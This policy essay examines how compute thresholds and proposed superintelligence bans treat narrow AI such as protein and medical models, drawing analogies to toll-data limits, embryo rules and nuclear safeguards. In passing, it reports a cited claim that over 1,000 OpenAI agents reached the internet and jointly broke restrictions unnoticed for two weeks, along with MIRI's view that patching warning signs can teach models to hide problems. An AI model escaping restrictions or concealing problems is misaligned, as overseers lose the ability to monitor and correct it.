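Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own losses. Kaplan, its chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but doubts that it can serve as a limit by itself, because it doesn't reflect the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by reinforcement. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported the figures Kaplan gave for OpenAI's models, with capability scores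 from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

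Kaplan also revealed that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models might still have been trained with more.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains in capability had come from better algorithms and not only from more computation. He warned that relying on the 10²⁶ figure alone could miss strong models, and said that the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, because of this threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold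 of 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible than a request for rules that mainly burden other companies.

Lowering the threshold would work only for a limited time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one could be trained under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months. The legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more models that nobody is worried about. Proposed treaties that limit training compute have the same problem.

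Compute was a poor guide to the risk of narrow AI even before these changes. A weather model can use an enormous amount of compute without helping anyone do harm. A protein-design model, which could help someone do harm, may need very little because it has much less to learn than a chatbot.

### Sorting by training data

If protein models are dangerous at a smaller scale than chatbots, a legislature could give them a lower threshold. President Biden's executive order on AI took this approach in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold a thousandfold, to 10²³, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

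The order would have worked better on ESM3 than the EU's guidelines do. The largest version is more than ten times over the biological threshold, and its lack of human language doesn't exempt it. The smaller versions, including the open one, fall below the threshold. But the order could cover some open models too. Anyone can download the largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs. By the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 22 times the threshold.

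The word "primarily" left a large gap in the order. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 40% of the computation on protein sequences and the rest on ordinary text. The model isn't primarily biological, so the general threshold of 10²⁶ applies and the developer has nothing to report. Yet the biological training alone uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 200 times the biological threshold. The order was also too broad, since a model that predicts which wheat plants will survive a drought learns from biological sequences too.

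A regulator could distinguish between models more precisely by looking at which biological data developers used to train them. The developers of the open ESM3 removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on the US list of Select Agents, which are pathogens and toxins the government considers especially dangerous. The 2023 order treated models the same way whether or not they had been trained on this data. A rule based on the contents of the data could exempt the wheat model and focus on the few models that had learned from dangerous pathogens. It would still have to cover later training, which can partly undo the effect of removing data.

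Officials would also need to see the training data to enforce such a rule. Companies often keep this data secret, and even when they disclose it, a list of several billion sequences is hard to check. Compute is a much cruder measure, but a regulator can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of data.

### Should the law regulate uses or models?

Wang and colleagues think regulators should generally avoid classifying AI systems by compute, size or training method and instead regulate what people do with them. A bank that unfairly refuses loans does the same harm whether it uses a large model, a small one or a spreadsheet. A rule about lending covers all three and won't go out of date when somebody invents a more efficient way to train models.

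They also warn that companies redesign their products to escape technical rules. EU law regulated crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, so some seed producers switched to mutagenesis, which uses radiation or chemicals to cause random genetic changes. The new crops may have been at least as risky, but they fell outside the rules. An AI developer could similarly add enough ordinary text to a biological model that it is no longer "primarily" biological.

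People who favour regulating models reply that some harms are too severe to address only at the point of use. Qureshi and colleagues give this reason, among others, for assessing ESM3 before release. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the same reason for informing regulators early about powerful general-purpose models. The Center for AI Policy likewise thought that rules based on use suited a time when nearly all AI was narrow.

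The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues would accept a technical rule as a last resort if regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and caused by the technology itself, and the rule does more good than harm. They discuss AI-assisted biological weapons as a possible case, and also mention filters that stop image generators from producing sexual images of real people, and bans on face recognition. So they wouldn't necessarily object to rules for ESM3, but they would want evidence that the model adds to the danger, and would first look at other ways to stop an attack, such as controls on laboratory materials.

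Much of the disagreement depends on whether the law can reach the person using the system in time. A football club has a known address, a permit it could lose and staff who can testify about how the software was used. If the club starts using it to track fans, a court can order the club to stop, though that won't undo the tracking that has already happened. Rules about use suit this kind of system well. Someone who downloads a protein model at home has no permit to lose, and the authorities may learn about the misuse only after an attack. To prevent one, a government has to intervene before the model is released or control the materials the person would need later.

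The amount of error a government should accept also depends on what it does with the systems it catches. Suppose a country has 1,000 biological models, 10 of them dangerous, and a threshold catches 8 of the dangerous models along with 90 harmless ones. If developers only have to fill in a report that takes a day, as a simple version of the 2023 order might require, the developers of the harmless models spend 90 days on reports. If the law bans every model above the threshold, the country loses 90 useful tools to stop the 8 dangerous ones. In both cases people can still download the two dangerous models that the threshold missed.

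## Should a ban on superintelligence exempt narrow AI?

Some campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and to restrict the work that leads towards it. Such a ban could cover useful narrow models. To address this, some drafters would limit all large training runs and let officials vote on exemptions, while others have tried to define superintelligence in a way that excludes narrow AI.

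### Exemptions by vote

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would create an international agency to supervise AI. *Article IV* of the draft sets these limits:

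| Computation used in training (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The agency must receive a report first, and can refuse, monitor or pause the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits would affect some narrow models. Training the largest version of ESM3, the protein-design model, took 7% more compute than the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, took roughly twice the limit. The treaty wouldn't stop people using these models, but nobody could train a successor with the same amount of compute without an exemption. Training the small version of ESM3 that anyone can download wouldn't need to be reported.

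The agency could grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Each exemption would need two-thirds of the votes on a 15-member executive council, or ten if every member voted. The council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The draft sets no upper limit on an exempted training run, so one for a medical model could in principle be a hundred times the normal maximum.

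It would be easier to raise the limit for everyone than to exempt one medical model. If the agency's staff proposed a higher limit and the council couldn't reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority of eight votes out of 15 could approve it. A drug company that failed to get an exemption would have a reason to lobby for a higher general limit, which would be much more dangerous than the exemption if the book is right. This is probably an oversight in what its drafters call a tentative text, but a real treaty would need to fix it.

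MIRI's researchers published a fuller version in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the same limits but gives control to the United States and China, though other countries could join later. A technical body would grant the exemptions, and either the United States or China could veto them.

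The two drafts set opposite defaults for mid-sized training runs and for exemptions. In the book's treaty, a mid-sized training run can go ahead if the agency neither replies within 30 days nor asks for more time, but an exemption needs ten countries to vote for it. In the fuller agreement, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a mid-sized run in writing, but an exemption stands unless one of the two countries objects. The two rivals will probably object often, though they might let each other's exemptions through if each wants the same favour later.

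Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limits. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their agreement would restrict research that improves general-purpose training methods. It would permit and encourage research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as that research doesn't advance general abilities.

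The transformer shows how hard it would be to apply that condition. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, it cut the computation developers needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. But its inventors tested it mainly on translation, so an official in 2017 could easily have classed it as research on an application. As a second safeguard, the agreement restricts developers to a list of approved techniques in any run above 10²² FLOP. A method discovered in medical research could still spread through small experiments, but nobody could use it in a large run until officials added it to the list.

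### Definitions that leave narrow AI out

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their American bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they had not yet released the full text, but their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out the main provisions. The summary defines superintelligence as a system that either "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

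The summary has no exemption for narrow AI, and under these definitions most narrow systems wouldn't need one. Nobody could easily turn a chess program or a credit scorer into something that matches people at a broad range of tasks. But the ban could cover a narrow product built on a general-purpose model. Suppose a hospital uses a large language model that its supplier has instructed to discuss only kidney disease. Someone could delete that instruction in seconds, so if the underlying model matches human performance across enough subjects, the product counts as superintelligence even if it is sold as a kidney adviser.

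That is a sensible way to stop a company from passing off a general model as a medical device. It could also ban useful products, depending on what "easily" means. Removing an instruction is easy by any standard. Retraining a model for three weeks at a cost of $200,000 would be easy for a large company and impossible for most people. Legislators or courts would have to decide whose ability counts.

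The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency sets safety rules. The summary doesn't define that phrase. A developer of large protein models would need that definition more than the one for superintelligence, because the pause might affect its work even though the permanent ban would not.

Five days after the American announcement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the UK parliament. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer. Bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

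ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft has no exemption for narrow AI, but a laboratory building an ordinary tumour detector wouldn't need one, because its system wouldn't meet this definition. Someone who intentionally works to develop superintelligence can't defend themselves by showing that they wanted to produce benefits "of any kind", or that the work was a sideline to other research, so hoping to cure cancer would be no defence.

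The British draft goes further than the American summary by regulating four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as chemical weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills and would have to manage other abilities that could carry over into them. For example, a company might train a medical AI to write code to analyse patient data, and find that the AI has also become better at breaking into hospital networks.

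The drug-design software that proposed 40,000 molecules probably wouldn't have this kind of skill, because people chose the goal and rewrote the scoring. An AI agent that picked the target, ran the same software and ordered the materials might well have it. The draft therefore separates two medical systems that an exemption for "medical technology" would treat alike.

| Proposal | What it would ban | How narrow AI could avoid the ban |
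|---|---|---|
| The book's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Two-thirds of the council vote for an exemption |
| MIRI's fuller agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | The technical body grants an exemption and neither the US nor China vetoes it |
| US bill, from its summary | Human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | It falls outside the definition, unless someone could easily modify it |
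| UK bill, in ControlAI's draft | The ability to damage national security by overpowering the authorities | It falls outside the definition, though developers must limit precursor skills |

### Can a law ban an outcome?

Several of these definitions depend on what a system could do to humanity or to a government. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that such definitions are useless in law. If a law bans whatever causes human extinction, nobody can show that a company broke it until everyone is dead. The post recommends copying nuclear treaties, which restrict measurable things such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, it suggests thresholds based on what a system can do, such as copy itself without help, acquire resources or systematically deceive people.

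The objection is too strong when applied to these proposals, because they cover systems that *could* cause the outcome, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to wait for the government to fall. But the prosecutor would have to prove that a system could overthrow it, and nobody can safely test that. The company's experts would say that the army would switch the system off, and a jury would have little basis for deciding who was right.

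The drafts seem to have been written with this problem in mind. The book's treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but the agency would presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build it. An inspector would only need to count operations. The British draft uses the precursor skills for a similar purpose. Both bills also include prison sentences, up to 20 years in the American one and life in the British one, which partly addresses the post's other worry, that companies would treat fines as a business expense.

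A ban needs exemptions when it is defined by something measurable, such as training compute, instead of by the outcome it is meant to prevent. A definition based on overthrowing governments already excludes ESM3, a protein model. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP covers the largest version of ESM3, because the limit is the same whether a model is trained on proteins or on the whole internet. The lawyer calls compute caps a blunt proxy that companies would find ways around. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities, but they reply that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A government that wants to act before training therefore has to accept a measure that covers some harmless models, and then decide which of them to exempt.

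### MIRI's argument about medicine

MIRI lists medicine as a possible exemption but doubts that a powerful medical AI would stay limited to medicine. Its *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* considers a single international project that has banned all its competitors, has no deadline and wants to help humanity as much as it safely can.

The argument is that some problems in medicine benefit from general intelligence, so if developers keep making a model better at medicine, it will eventually become better at reasoning about everything else. This would happen even if the model were trained only on medical facts, because those facts reflect the wider world.

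For example, suppose some patients in a clinical trial stop taking the drug once they feel better, and others hide the fact that they drink. The trial's results then depend partly on this behaviour. A model that keeps getting better at predicting the results will at some point benefit from learning how patients behave, even though nobody trained it on psychology texts.

MIRI also thinks that some subjects make an AI dangerous sooner than others. Its list includes programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory, which studies how people should act when the result depends on what others do. It therefore sketches a less dangerous design, in which a weak AI would read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second AI on those facts instead of the papers, because the papers mention the outside world and reveal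 a good deal about the people who wrote them.

The developers would gradually make the second AI more capable and stop at the first warning sign, such as the kinds of behaviour Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose model from 2024, already showed. MIRI thinks such a project might find cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before it had to stop.

Even so, MIRI wouldn't try it, mainly because of who would be in charge. MIRI argues that when AI companies see a warning sign, they try one fix after another until the sign disappears, then carry on. This can train a model to hide the problem without removing its cause. MIRI knows of perhaps five or ten people it would trust to stop instead. It adds that governments shouldn't rely on MIRI to choose them, because a sensible world wouldn't make policy by putting the researchers MIRI prefers in charge of something that could kill everyone.

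This last point counts against exemptions in general as well as this project. If medical AI above 10²⁴ FLOP were exempt, someone would have to watch for warning signs and stop the work while it was producing cures. The treaty gives that job to an agency whose members would include countries hoping to benefit from the cures.

### Strong systems that stayed narrow

Some narrow systems have become extremely good at their tasks without becoming general. AlphaZero taught itself to play chess far better than any human without learning anything about politics or its own developers. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes so well that two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. ESM3, another protein model, can't read a sentence even in its largest version.

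AlphaZero is weak evidence against MIRI's argument because chess, unlike medicine, is a closed world. The rules determine everything that can happen, and no fact about human beings would help a program win when it plays against itself.

AlphaFold is better evidence, since proteins are part of the same messy world as patients. It shows that one important biological problem could be largely solved without general intelligence. But its task has a fixed form, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and scientists had already measured many thousands of correct answers. MIRI worries about a system that keeps improving at medicine as a whole, including choosing which experiments to run and working out why a trial failed. No existing narrow model does this.

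The systems that do handle a wide range of medical work mostly support MIRI's side. Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions in Utah because it can hold a conversation about side effects, and it came from a chatbot that discussed all kinds of health problems. Nobody seems to have built an AI with broad medical skill from filtered medical facts alone, so we don't know how much medical work such a system could handle before it became general, or whether it would be useful by then.

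The evidence suggests that "medical technology" is a poor description for an exemption. It covers a model that predicts whether a molecule will damage the liver, which would hardly need to learn anything about people. It also covers an AI doctor that has to persuade a reluctant patient to take a pill. If MIRI is right, the AI doctor would be dangerous much sooner.

Self-driving cars, which are on the list of possible exemptions, raise a similar question because they need to predict what people will do, and MIRI's note lists predicting individual humans among the dangerous subjects. Predicting whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb in the next two seconds requires far less than mastering psychology. However, a developer could use the exemption to train a much more general model of human behaviour and truthfully say that it was for driving.

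### Can narrow tools replace the demand for general AI?

Some people who oppose superintelligence are much more hopeful about narrow AI than MIRI is. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the main danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would instead build "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three.

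AlphaFold would count as a tool because it is neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car would count because it acts by itself but only on roads. A general-purpose chatbot could also count, as long as it only answers questions. Aguirre's category is therefore wider than narrow AI, which makes it easier to turn a tool into a system that no longer qualifies. Developers can give a chatbot autonomy by connecting it to a web browser and a bank account, but they would have to build a new model to make a credit scorer general. Autonomy seems the easiest of the three properties to add later, so an exemption for tools would be safer if it required them to lack generality.

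Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs a programme at the same institute, applies the argument to cancer in her essay *AI vs Cancer*. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said that the AI now helping patients comes from scientists who build models for one problem with carefully prepared data. Her examples include reading mammograms, predicting whether a drug will be toxic, designing molecules and helping surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. She complains that companies cite the success of these tools as evidence for a completely different product.

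Javorsky also doubts that medicine is short of intelligence. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, yet the number of new treatments has stayed roughly flat. There are already more scientists with ideas than laboratories to test them in. She points out that companies expected to spend more than $540 billion on superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026, about 75 times the US National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion.

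Javorsky is probably right that experiments are a serious bottleneck. If a laboratory can test only ten molecules a month, an AI that suggests a million more won't help much, but one that picks a better ten could help a great deal. Choosing well may require the broad reasoning that she thinks medicine can do without. The figures on medical knowledge don't settle this, because publishing more papers doesn't mean understanding them better. The spending comparison is also of limited use, because investors fund general AI expecting to sell it, and a ban wouldn't move their money to cancer research unless a government taxed it or offered them something equally profitable.

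The main weakness in the idea that narrow tools can replace the demand for general AI is that most customers want one system that can write software, answer email and summarise a contract. They would need dozens of narrow tools to do the same work. Narrow tools could still remove much of the argument for general AI, since they could help cure cancer, which is the benefit that politicians find hardest to resist. But even some of the medical demand is for general AI. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* lists reducing medical bureaucracy among Javorsky's realistic uses of AI, and a general-purpose language model is the obvious tool for that.

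Narrow tools can also increase the demand for general ones. A laboratory with twenty specialised biology programs has good reason to want an agent that can operate them all. A ban that encouraged narrow AI would have to deal with that demand for as long as the ban lasted.

### What would a ban cost?

Critics of a ban think no exemption could make it acceptable. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to the American bill the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance research and lower costs for families. ITIF's earlier statement, *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), described current AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats"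 and proposed monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead of a ban.

That description was easier to defend in December 2025 than it is now. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by themselves in 2026 and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident shows that monitoring can fail even inside the company that built the system, though it doesn't show that AI could destroy humanity.

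ITIF credits current AI with medical breakthroughs, and a ban that exempted narrow tools could preserve many of them. It would still lose the benefits that only a more general system could provide, such as noticing a link between a heart drug and a rare cancer because it understood all the medical literature. Nobody knows how large that loss would be. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial abilities, and they think doing so is worthwhile.

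Suppose a laboratory wants an exemption to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a narrow model that predicts which mutations cause cancer. If officials refuse, the laboratory can still train a smaller version below the limit, so the harm from refusing is the difference between what the two versions could achieve. That might mean finding a treatment three months later or not finding it at all. A laboratory asking for an exemption should therefore have to show what the smaller model can't do.

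The slippery-slope test can show how much risk would justify refusal. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. Suppose the larger model would prevent one in a thousand of those deaths for one year, saving about 10,000 lives. Suppose also that the feared result is a superintelligence that kills all 8 billion people. The expected deaths equal the lives saved if the exemption raises the chance of that result by 10,000 ÷ 8 billion, or about 1 in 800,000.

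For a mutation predictor that outputs only a list of scores, the added risk could well be below 1 in 800,000. For an AI that plans its own cancer research, someone who takes MIRI's argument seriously would put the risk far higher. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so an official would have to judge what kind of system it is. Most of the disagreement between Castro and MIRI is over how to judge the research AI. Audits and incident reports are a reasonable way to learn from mistakes, unless the first serious mistake could leave no time for corrections.

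### The political trade

Campaigners have good reasons to promise that a ban would spare narrow AI, since the promise allows a politician to support the ban without seeming to oppose cancer research. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which more than 100 British parliamentarians support, praises specialised AI for advancing science and medicine before it warns about superintelligence. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quotes Andrea Miotti of ControlAI as saying that a ban could leave "many benign specialised AI applications" untouched. Sobel also opened the case for the British bill with AI's benefits for medicine. These examples don't prove that the promise won anyone over.

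Suppose 45 of 100 legislators would support a ban with no exemptions, and another 15 would join them if it exempted medical AI. With the exemption, the ban would pass with 60 votes. If its supporters refuse to offer the exemption because they fear a slippery slope, they lose the whole ban, which is another case of losing a good policy through that fear.

The same exemption creates groups with an interest in widening it. After five years, an exempted medical project would have a large cluster of chips, staff who know how to train very big models, and patients who depend on the results. It could ask for a larger training run on the grounds that the last one did no harm. A battery company could argue that its research deserves the same treatment as medicine. Under MIRI's fuller agreement, such groups could take their case to the research division, which can change the boundaries of restricted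 research at the request of researchers or organisations. They could also ask for their work to be included among the "other activities" that the director-general considers safe.

An exempted project would also make it quicker to break the ban. Scher and colleagues worry about how fast a country could build superintelligence if it abandoned the agreement. A country with a big medical project would already have the chips, the engineers and recent experience of training above the limit, so it would only have to change the data.

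Even if the law had no exemptions, companies would still try to get their systems permitted. Under the British and American bills, they would argue to regulators and courts that their systems fall outside the definition. A vote on an exemption is at least public, and opponents can see what the project has asked for. If a regulator gradually comes to accept that a certain kind of medical agent has no precursor skills, the law could come to permit more systems without a vote.

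A ban can also include conditions for lifting it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported on a public statement that calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". A successful medical exemption could help to meet both conditions, because patients would be grateful for it and its researchers could point to years of work without an accident. But if MIRI is right about how medical AI becomes general, most of that safe record would come from the years before the AI became dangerous.

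## What keeps a narrow permission narrow?

A medical project exempted from a ban on superintelligence would probably ask for a broader exemption, so the ban would need limits that hold under pressure. Governments have set similar limits in other fields for decades, and some held under heavy pressure while others failed the first time anyone tested them.

### A purpose limit: Germany's toll data

Since 2005, Germany has charged heavy lorries by the kilometre for using its motorways. To calculate the toll, the operator, Toll Collect, records each lorry's number plate, its route, and the place and time of payment. Inspectors can also photograph the vehicle and note the driver's name. Anyone who combined these records could reconstruct a driver's movements.

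The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers a proposal would give the government, and what each would make easier later. Germany's toll gave the state a lot of information and nationwide tools, so the police were always likely to want access.

Germany's 2002 toll law said that officials could use the data only for the toll. This limit proved too weak because it left judges to decide what happened when it conflicted with the ordinary rules of criminal procedure. In August 2003, after someone stole a container lorry fitted with a toll unit, a local court in Gummersbach read the limit narrowly and ordered the seizure of the data. In 2004 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, added a sentence that forbids anyone to pass on, use or seize the data under any other law.

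The limit on using toll records was tested again in 2005, when prosecutors couldn't consult them while investigating a driver who had used a lorry to kill someone. The interior minister announced work on a bill to lift the limit, according to Humanistische Union's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*. The civil liberties group objected that parliament had approved the toll system only because of that limit.

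*Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2005), a report by parliament's research service, gave the minister some support. It concluded that no existing law let the police use the data, but that this might raise constitutional doubts if toll records were the only way to solve a capital crime. It suggested that legislators consider moving the toll rules closer to general data-protection law, which allows some sharing for prosecutions. Legislators kept the ban anyway, and carried it over when a new toll law replaced the old one in 2011.

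In 2021 they made one exception. EU rules let a foreign haulier make three deliveries inside Germany within seven days of an international one, and some hauliers forged their paperwork to make more. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) let the federal freight office check a suspect's toll data, but only for the first stretch of road after the lorry entered Germany and the last before it left. The exception was to end on 31 December 2025, because by then lorries on international routes would need a new tachograph, a device that records where a vehicle has been. In *Erfolg im Kampf gegen Sozialdumping und unfairen Wettbewerb auf der Straße*, Lühmann and Schiefner (2021) presented these restrictions as their party's answer to data protection concerns.

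That end date seems to have worked. The German hauliers' association wanted the data opened for these checks and sent its arguments to the ministry and members of parliament in August 2025, as the Lobbyregister's *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026) records. Parliament amended the toll law four weeks before the deadline but didn't use the opportunity to renew the exception. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) extended a toll exemption for zero-emission lorries that was due to end on the same day as the data exception, but it left that exception and the general ban unchanged.

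The ban has lasted partly because changing it requires an open vote to delete a sentence that exists only to keep the police out. In Bulgaria, where toll data had weaker protection, three ministers gave the police access to toll camera records by signing an instruction, without a vote in parliament. *ВАС събори достъпа на МВР до данните от тол камерите*, in the newspaper Сега, reports that the country's Supreme Administrative Court declared the access void, partly because the ministers hadn't assessed the effect on data protection. The ruling was still open to appeal.

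A purpose limit on one database does not restrict other sources of the same facts. The Bundestag has given Germany's intelligence services covert access to data from vehicles, including routes and parking positions. *Die Auto-Branche als verlängerter Arm der Geheimdienste* lists hauliers, manufacturers, repair shops and rental firms among the businesses that must supply it. An intelligence officer could therefore learn a lorry's route from the haulier even if a purpose limit barred access to the toll record of the same journey.

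### A bright line: the 14-day limit

British law lets scientists study a human embryo in the laboratory for 14 days, or until the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner. The streak is a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, parliament adopted it in 1990, and many other countries copied it.

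Warnock admitted that a number close to 14 would have worked as well for the day limit on embryo research. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her on what mattered, which was that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". Like the six-person jury, the limit is slightly arbitrary but unambiguous. An inspector needs only a laboratory's dates to check compliance, and a scientist can't argue that day 17 falls within the limit.

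The 14-day rule's long stability is less impressive because the rule has only really been tested for about ten years. For its first quarter of a century, hardly anyone was able to break it, since embryos rarely survived more than a few days in a dish. By 2016 researchers could keep them alive for nearly two weeks, and BioEdge's *UK scientists to push for 28-day limit on cultivation of embryos* reported that some already wanted to double the limit.

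Pressure to extend the limit has grown steadily since then. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research called for public discussion that could inform a change in the rules, according to the law firm Bristows' *Human embryo research*. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended extending the limit from 14 days to 28, as BioNews reported in *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. Some opponents reject all embryo research, while others want scientists to make better use of the first 14 days before seeking a longer limit.

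Parliament hadn't changed the law by June 2026, when the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* briefed members for a debate. By then embryos could survive in the laboratory past day 14, and laboratories were destroying them on that day because the law required it. The council had also organised a meeting of more than 100 members of the public to discuss the rule, and announced the meeting in *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026).

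A vote for 28 days could be a step on a slippery slope, even though it wouldn't be function creep, since everyone would know that the limit had doubled. The main argument for 28 is that scientists can now grow embryos for longer and would learn something useful by doing so. The same argument will apply again once embryos survive to day 28, so supporters would need a reason for stopping there that doesn't depend on what laboratories can do.

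### Inspection: nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. A government declares what it has, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare their results with the records:

**Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If the inspectors find 82 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is roughly the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb. In a plant that handles tonnes of material, measurement errors can hide a loss of that size, so inspectors also rely on the seals and cameras.

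The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, makes these checks compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. In return, it recognises their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. This is a narrow permission on a very large scale. It needs checks because a reactor that makes electricity or medical isotopes also makes plutonium, which can be used in weapons.

India's 1974 nuclear test is a famous failure of a peaceful-use permission, and it used plutonium from a reactor that inspectors had no right to inspect. Canada agreed to supply the reactor in 1956, a year before the IAEA existed, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, and it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It exploded the device on 18 May 1974.

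India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. The United States had spent years studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and harbours, and the treaty has an article on their peaceful uses, so the phrase was less absurd than it sounds now. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned India in 1971 that Canada wouldn't accept this interpretation, but the original agreement never said whether an explosion could be peaceful.

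Canada stopped its nuclear assistance within days. The main exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975 and published common rules in 1978. The rules required buyers to accept inspection of what they bought and promise not to use it for any kind of nuclear explosive. Like the Bundestag after the Gummersbach ruling, the exporters changed the wording to rule out the interpretation that had made the earlier promise ineffective.

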